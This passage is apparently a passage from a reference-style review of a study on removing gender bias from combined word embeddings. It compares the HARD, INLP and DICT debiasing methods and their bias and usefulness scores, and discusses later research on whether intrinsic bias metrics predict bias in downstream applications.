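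Measured as an average absolute cosine with the gender direction, the two-source estimate of this leak is about 0.03 to 0.06. That is not negligible, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 0.08 across 327 occupation words in the undebiased Word2vec embedding. But the direction of the leak is essentially random, so "nurse" could move toward "he" as easily as toward "she". Words with similar meanings would tend to move together, because their vectors are similar. If the maths words had little bias left, a shift in either direction could raise their WEAT score, because Kaneko and colleagues report absolute values.

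The proof shows only that averaging debiased embeddings is not guaranteed to keep them debiased. Kaneko and colleagues did not measure how much bias returns. The proof also gives no reason to prefer debiasing before and after averaging (*both*) to debiasing only afterwards (*post*), since a single HARD pass after averaging sets the component along the new gender direction to zero, whether or not the source embeddings were debiased first.

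Debiasing the sources as well can remove gender information that debiasing only the combined embedding would leave behind. Suppose "nurse" has a component of 0.34 toward "she" in one source and 0.10 in another, and the two are concatenated. Applying HARD afterwards removes one shared direction, which subtracts 0.22 from each half and leaves 0.12 and −0.12 (before rescaling). These cancel along the combined gender direction, so comparing the result with "he" and "she" would show no bias, but a program that uses each half separately could still pick up the remaining components. Debiasing the sources first removes both.

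### What the scores show

The table gives the bias scores that Kaneko and colleagues reported for each debiasing method, averaged over the five ways of combining embeddings. The source rows are averages over the four source embeddings, and the second row is an average for the undebiased meta-embeddings, calculated for this report.

| Embedding | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, undebiased | 1.22 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
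| Meta-embeddings, undebiased | 1.35 | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| HARD, sources only | 0.93 | 0.45 | 7.7 |
| HARD, pre | 0.93 | 0.48 | 9.7 |
| HARD, post | 0.84 | 0.50 | 9.2 |
| HARD, both | 0.86 | 0.40 | 9.1 |
| INLP, sources only | 0.91 | 0.43 | 12.2 |
| INLP, pre | 0.95 | 0.49 | 13.2 |
| INLP, post | 0.91 | 0.48 | 12.5 |
| INLP, both | 0.86 | 0.37 | 12.2 |
| DICT, sources only | 0.97 | 0.51 | 12.9 |
| DICT, pre | 1.01 | 0.50 | 14.2 |
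| DICT, post | 0.97 | 0.51 | 13.8 |
| DICT, both | 0.89 | 0.44 | 14.1 |

Debiasing in any of the three settings is better than not debiasing the meta-embedding at all. *Both* has the lowest score in seven of the nine comparisons (three debiasing methods on three tests). *Post* scores lower than *Both* in the other two, which are HARD on WEAT (0.84 against 0.86) and DICT on SemBias (13.8 against 14.1).

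The paper's text mentions only the first exception, and its table marks DICT's 14.1 as the least biased result. This oversight affects one of the main conclusions, that *both* is best on two of the three tests, because WAT is the only test on which *both* is best with all three debiasing methods.

The largest gains are also on WAT, where *both* lowers the score relative to *post* by 0.10 with HARD, 0.11 with INLP and 0.07 with DICT. These changes are large for a test that covers thousands of words, and larger than the rise that combining caused. On SemBias the two settings differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, or about one question in 440. On WEAT, *both* is better by 0.05 with INLP and 0.08 with DICT.

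Kaneko and colleagues also counted the separate results behind these averages. *Both* did worse than *pre* or *post* in only five of the 45 results (three debiasing methods, five ways of combining and three tests). If the three settings were equally good, *both* would come first in about 15. The results are not independent, because they share the same sources and test words, but 40 is far more than expected by chance. The count includes small differences, however, and the paper does not list the five exceptions.

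### The cost in usefulness

Debiasing could also remove useful information. This table compares the usefulness of the undebiased meta-embeddings (scores again averaged by this reference) with that of the debiased sources and the *both* setting.

| Embedding | SimLex | MEN | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-embeddings, undebiased | 43.2 | 81.2 | 89.3 |
| HARD, sources only | 44.2 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
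| HARD, both | 44.1 | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| INLP, sources only | 43.6 | 79.2 | 88.7 |
| INLP, both | 44.2 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| DICT, sources only | 47.2 | 82.1 | 88.8 |
| DICT, both | 46.3 | 84.6 | 89.9 |

With HARD and INLP, debiasing both before and after combining lowers the meta-embeddings' scores by 1.5 to 2.1 points on MEN and 0.7 to 1.6 on tagging, but raises their SimLex score by about a point. DICT improves all three scores, probably because the definitions add information that was missing from the original text.

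The losses are modest, but they remove much of the reason for combining embeddings. HARD-debiased sources score higher on all three checks than the *both* meta-embeddings made from them. With INLP, combining gains 0.6 points on SimLex and loses 0.1 on MEN and on tagging. Combining brings a clear benefit only with DICT, on MEN and tagging.

### Is it better not to combine at all?

Anyone who already has debiased sources could use one of them instead of combining them. *Pre* is more biased than the average debiased source in seven of nine cases, equal in one (HARD on WEAT) and less biased in one (DICT on WAT), so combining seems to raise bias scores even after debiasing. *Both* has lower bias scores than the debiased sources in six of the nine cases. But on SemBias, HARD-debiased sources score 7.7, the best result in the table, against 9.1 for *both*.

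The baseline itself is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and colleagues list scores for each debiased source, averaged over the three debiasing methods. The average of those scores over the four sources should match the average of the "sources only" rows above, but it does not. The two averages are 1.04 and 0.94 for WEAT, 0.49 and 0.46 for WAT, and 12.4 and 10.9 for SemBias. If the higher figures are right, *pre* is on average no more biased than its debiased sources on any test. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

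*Both* also has the advantage of debiasing twice, so a fair comparison would include a single source debiased twice. The study leaves this out. The omission should hardly matter for HARD, because a second pass on the same embedding has almost nothing left to subtract. But a second pass of INLP means another full series of projections, which could matter a good deal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the embedding less. INLP did get better WEAT scores, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers had already stopped working. Extra rounds can therefore change an embedding's scores without removing any more gender information that a linear classifier could use.

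The proof allows a sharper check, which is to apply HARD debiasing again after concatenation. If concatenation preserves the debiasing, this second pass should achieve very little. It estimates the gender direction afresh, but if the first pass equalised the ten defining pairs, the two words in each pair now differ within each source only along that source's old gender direction. The new direction must then be a combination of the old ones, and the neutral words are already perpendicular to all of them.

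The printed WEAT and WAT scores are averages over all five combination methods, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the second round of debiasing helped after concatenation. With HARD, the average WAT score falls from 0.48 under *pre* to 0.40 under *both*. This could have happened with no change for concatenation if the scores for the other four methods fell by an average of 0.10. Kaneko and colleagues write that the advantage of *both* does not depend on how the sources are combined, but they could have counted a tie between *pre* and *both* as consistent with that statement.

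## Do several debiasing methods together remove more bias, and what do the scores show?

Kaneko and colleagues proposed a method that debiases one source embedding separately with HARD, INLP and DICT, then combines the three results. On all three bias tests, the combined embeddings score lower than the average of the three methods. But they beat the best single method only on WAT, and Kaneko and colleagues did not check for the hidden gender information that motivated the method.

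### What HARD leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that HARD mostly hides gender bias instead of removing it. After HARD, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women. HARD changes neutral words only along the gender direction, so most of them stay about as close to each other as before.

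To measure this, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in a word2vec embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They had an algorithm sort the words into two clusters without information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 99.9 percent accuracy before HARD and 92.5 percent after. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 98.3 percent of them before HARD and 88.9 percent after.

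Strongly biased words are the easiest to separate, so these percentages would probably be lower for typical words. But the pattern also appears in a general list of occupations. The number of male-leaning words among an occupation's nearest neighbours correlated with its original bias at 0.75 before HARD and still at 0.61 afterwards.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests on the debiased embedding. In the maths and science tests, they used first names instead of words like "girl" and "her", which HARD treats explicitly. All three associations remained statistically significant, though barely for science against art (p = 0.047). A low WEAT score after HARD may therefore depend on which gendered words are in the test.

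Both researchers later co-wrote the paper that introduced INLP, which goes further than HARD but also leaves some gender information behind.

### Three debiased versions of one embedding

Kaneko and colleagues chose HARD partly because of this known weakness. They wanted to see whether the other two methods could make up for it. If $s(w)$ is a word's vector in one source and $M$ is any of the five ways of combining embeddings, the new vector is

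$$m(w) = M\big(d_{\text{HARD}}(s(w)),\; d_{\text{INLP}}(s(w)),\; d_{\text{DICT}}(s(w))\big)$$

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki call this Single-Source Multi-Debiasing. Concatenating the three versions gives 900 numbers per word. They did not combine several sources with several debiasing methods, because concatenating all twelve versions would take 3,600 numbers per word.

Each cell below gives the score for the original source, the average score for its debiased versions across the three methods, and the average score for multi-debiasing across the five ways of combining.

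| Source | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 1.31, 1.08, 0.98 | 0.47, 0.46, 0.44 | 17.0, 11.7, 9.8 |
| GloVe | 1.17, 1.01, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.32 | 17.0, 11.9, 11.0 |
| fastText (Common Crawl) | 1.31, 1.14, 1.05 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.41 | 13.2, 12.5, 8.9 |
| fastText (Wikipedia) | 1.08, 0.94, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.44 | 15.2, 13.4, 12.1 |

Multi-debiasing has the lowest score in all 12 cells. These scores are averages drawn from 60 separate results (four sources, five ways of combining and three tests), and Kaneko and colleagues report that multi-debiasing did worse than the debiased sources in only four of them. The gains vary in size. On WAT, GloVe's score falls by 0.20 between the second and third figures, while Word2vec's falls by 0.02. GloVe accounts for more than half of the average WAT gain, and the researchers do not explain why.

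Multi-debiased embeddings are about as useful as the average debiased version, scoring 0.6 points lower on SimLex, 0.8 higher on MEN and the same on tagging. DICT alone averages higher than multi-debiasing on all three, by 3.9 points on SimLex, 0.5 on MEN and 0.7 on tagging. Kaneko and colleagues write that multi-debiasing produces the highest-quality embeddings because it has the most top scores in their table, but that table leaves out the separate results for each debiasing method, which appear elsewhere in the paper.

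### Better than average, but not always better than the best

The middle figure in each cell is an average of three methods, so a weak method makes it easier to beat. Someone choosing a debiasing method would want to know whether combining all three is better than using the best one alone, so the next table compares those two options. Its scores are averages over the four sources, calculated for this report.

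| Embedding | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three methods, from the scores by source | 1.04 | 0.49 | 12.4 |
| Average of the three methods, from the scores by method | 0.94 | 0.46 | 10.9 |
| Best single method | 0.91 (INLP) | 0.43 (INLP) | 7.7 (HARD) |
| Multi-debiasing | 0.93 | 0.40 | 10.5 |

INLP alone does slightly better than multi-debiasing on WEAT, and HARD alone does much better on SemBias. WAT is the only test where multi-debiasing beats every method used alone.

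The first two rows show the mismatch described earlier, so this comparison is also uncertain. If the second row is right, multi-debiasing has almost no advantage on WEAT, even over the average method. If the first row is right, the single methods' printed scores are too low on average, and multi-debiasing might beat INLP on WEAT. HARD would still lead on SemBias if the error were spread evenly over the three methods, but not if it were entirely in HARD's score. The WAT advantage holds whichever row is right.

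Multi-debiasing could still be a reasonable compromise for someone who does not know which kind of bias will matter, because no single method is best on all three tests and none beats multi-debiasing on all three. But someone with four sources could instead use HARD both before and after combining them, which scored as well as multi-debiasing on WAT and better on the other two tests.

### Combining keeps what each method missed

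Combining debiased versions can also preserve gender information that remains in any one of them, which the scores do not show. (This argument is the reference's own, not the paper's.) Concatenation copies the HARD version into the new vector unchanged, so a classifier that can recover gender from the HARD version can also recover it from the combined vector by ignoring the other 600 numbers. The globally linear method and the autoencoder also tend to keep this information, because they are designed to produce a combined vector from which each version can be rebuilt.

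Averaging reduces the bias that each method missed but does not remove it. Suppose "nurse" has a component of −0.28 along the gender direction and −0.20 along a second, perpendicular direction that also carries gender information. One method removes only the first component, and another removes only the second. Averaging the two results leaves half of each component, −0.14 and −0.10. Applying the methods one after the other would leave zero along both directions. Kaneko and colleagues did not test debiasing in sequence, which seems a more direct way for each method to remove bias that the others miss.

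Combining methods could lower the scores if they leave errors in opposite directions. Suppose that maths words are closer than art words to the male words by 0.03 after one method, and further away by 0.02 after another. If the standard deviation is 0.05 in both versions, the WEAT effect sizes are 0.6 and −0.4, with an average absolute value of 0.5. Concatenating the two versions, with all vectors at length one, averages the gaps to 0.005. If the standard deviation stays the same, the effect size is 0.1, even though the combined vector still contains both versions.

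If all the versions are biased in the same direction, concatenating such vectors cannot give a lower WEAT effect size than the best version has. The combined gap is the average of the separate gaps, while the combined standard deviation is at most the average of the separate ones. Concatenation can beat the best method on a WEAT test only if some versions are biased in opposite directions, so that their biases cancel. The printed scores cannot show whether this happened, because they are averages of absolute values.

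Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and classification experiments would have been a better check. WEAT, WAT and SemBias all compare words with explicitly gendered words or names, but the criticism of HARD was about similarities among supposedly neutral words. The study therefore does not show whether multi-debiasing fixes the weakness that motivated it.

### Do lower scores mean fairer programs?

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only static embeddings and binary gender, and left racial and religious bias for later work. They do not claim that their results hold for every debiasing method. They also warn that a program using debiased meta-embeddings may still be biased, because the results of general bias tests do not always match those of tests on a finished application.

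They base that warning partly on Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, who knew of no earlier research confirming that less biased embeddings lead to less biased programs. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, measured WEAT each time, and trained programs on each version. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution), and the researchers checked whether these made more mistakes when a woman had a stereotypically male job. Others detected hate speech, and the researchers compared their accuracy across target groups.

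Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no correlation between WEAT and application bias that held in all conditions. The clearest correlation was moderate, for coreference with word2vec, and it was absent with fastText. They did not test HARD, but they expected methods like it to change WEAT only superficially, without reducing bias in applications, because these methods leave the clusters of neighbouring words intact.

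Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the problem was partly a mismatch of topics, since the earlier study had used WEAT lists about careers, maths and science to predict bias about particular jobs. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and measured WEAT with words taken from the coreference test. The rank correlation between WEAT and coreference bias was then 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard WEAT lists. For gender bias in hate speech detection, the correlation was only −0.14 to 0.33, even with matched lists.

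The high correlations were obtained under favourable conditions, since Katô and Miyao had altered those embeddings using an expanded version of the same word lists. Even so, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce a gap of about 0.1 between the coreference program's accuracy (F1 score) on stereotypical sentences and on anti-stereotypical ones.

The 2022 study used standard WEAT lists, so its WEAT scores are weak evidence of how a coreference program would behave. Neither of these studies used WAT or SemBias, so they provide no evidence about WAT, the one test on which multi-debiasing clearly did best.

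Bias measurements for language models also depend on topic and data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated a bias measure on a different dataset, and its strong correlation with application bias disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). According to a literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

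### Later work on debiasing and its measurement

Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024), in *Optimization of Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, found that many recent debiasing methods were not significantly better than HARD. They tuned each method's training words and settings, which earlier comparisons had ignored, and kept separate data for the final evaluation. Kaneko and colleagues had used default settings and reported no significance tests, so the small differences between their three methods, such as 0.91 against 0.93 on WEAT, are weak grounds for preferring one.

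In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) checked bias measures against a known amount of bias. They trained 11 versions each of two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on text in which the share of sentences with male words ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A good measure should rank the versions in the same order as those shares. For the five measures they tested, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.60.

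Kaneko and Bollegala had proposed the two measures that did best. Changing the share of male sentences may also affect how often a model predicts "he" more than it affects stereotypes about particular jobs. The authors suggested that the approach might also work for word embeddings and could show which of WEAT, WAT and SemBias best tracks a known change.

Standard benchmarks may also understate how much debiasing harms performance. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) noted that debiasing mainly affects gendered and stereotyped words, which may be rare in a benchmark. When they tested on data containing such words, they found that ordinary evaluations had consistently underestimated the effects of debiasing. They studied language models, but SimLex, MEN and the tagging task could have the same problem, since the 2022 study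 did not report separate scores for gendered or stereotyped words.

How well general bias tests predict bias in applications may depend on whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers for a particular task, while prompting only gives it instructions or examples. In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024, published in 2025 as *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*), Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin compared three general bias tests with three application tests on eight small language models. The correlations were between −0.02 and 0.25 with fine-tuning, and between 0.29 and 0.44 with prompting. Their explanation is that prompting changes the model less, so a test of the original model remains more relevant.

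Prompting gave a higher correlation than fine-tuning in all nine pairings of tests. But with only eight models, a single correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level (this reference's calculation), and none is near that. The result is also of limited use for static embeddings, which cannot take prompts. Programs that use static embeddings usually have to be trained for their task, so the weaker correlations from fine-tuning are probably more relevant to them.

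### Combining language models

More recent studies have tested how combining language models affects bias, with mixed results. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, had models choose among three people of different ages, genders and races, then pass their probabilities and reasons to other models. After four rounds with GPT-4o-mini, the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the probabilities are, was 2.04 times the first model's. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, reduced bias by selecting seven models for each question and having one draft an answer for the others to approve. The age bias score fell from 0.25 for a single model to 0.10. In the same study, passing answers along a chain often failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

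These systems exchange text or pool finished answers, while a meta-embedding merges word vectors, so neither result replicates the 2022 study. The closest parallel is probably *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), in which Abels and Lenaerts asked language models to judge whether news headlines were real. Simply averaging the models' ratings could make bias worse, because the models were too alike for their errors to cancel. Giving models different weights for different kinds of headline reduced the bias, as did adding human judges.
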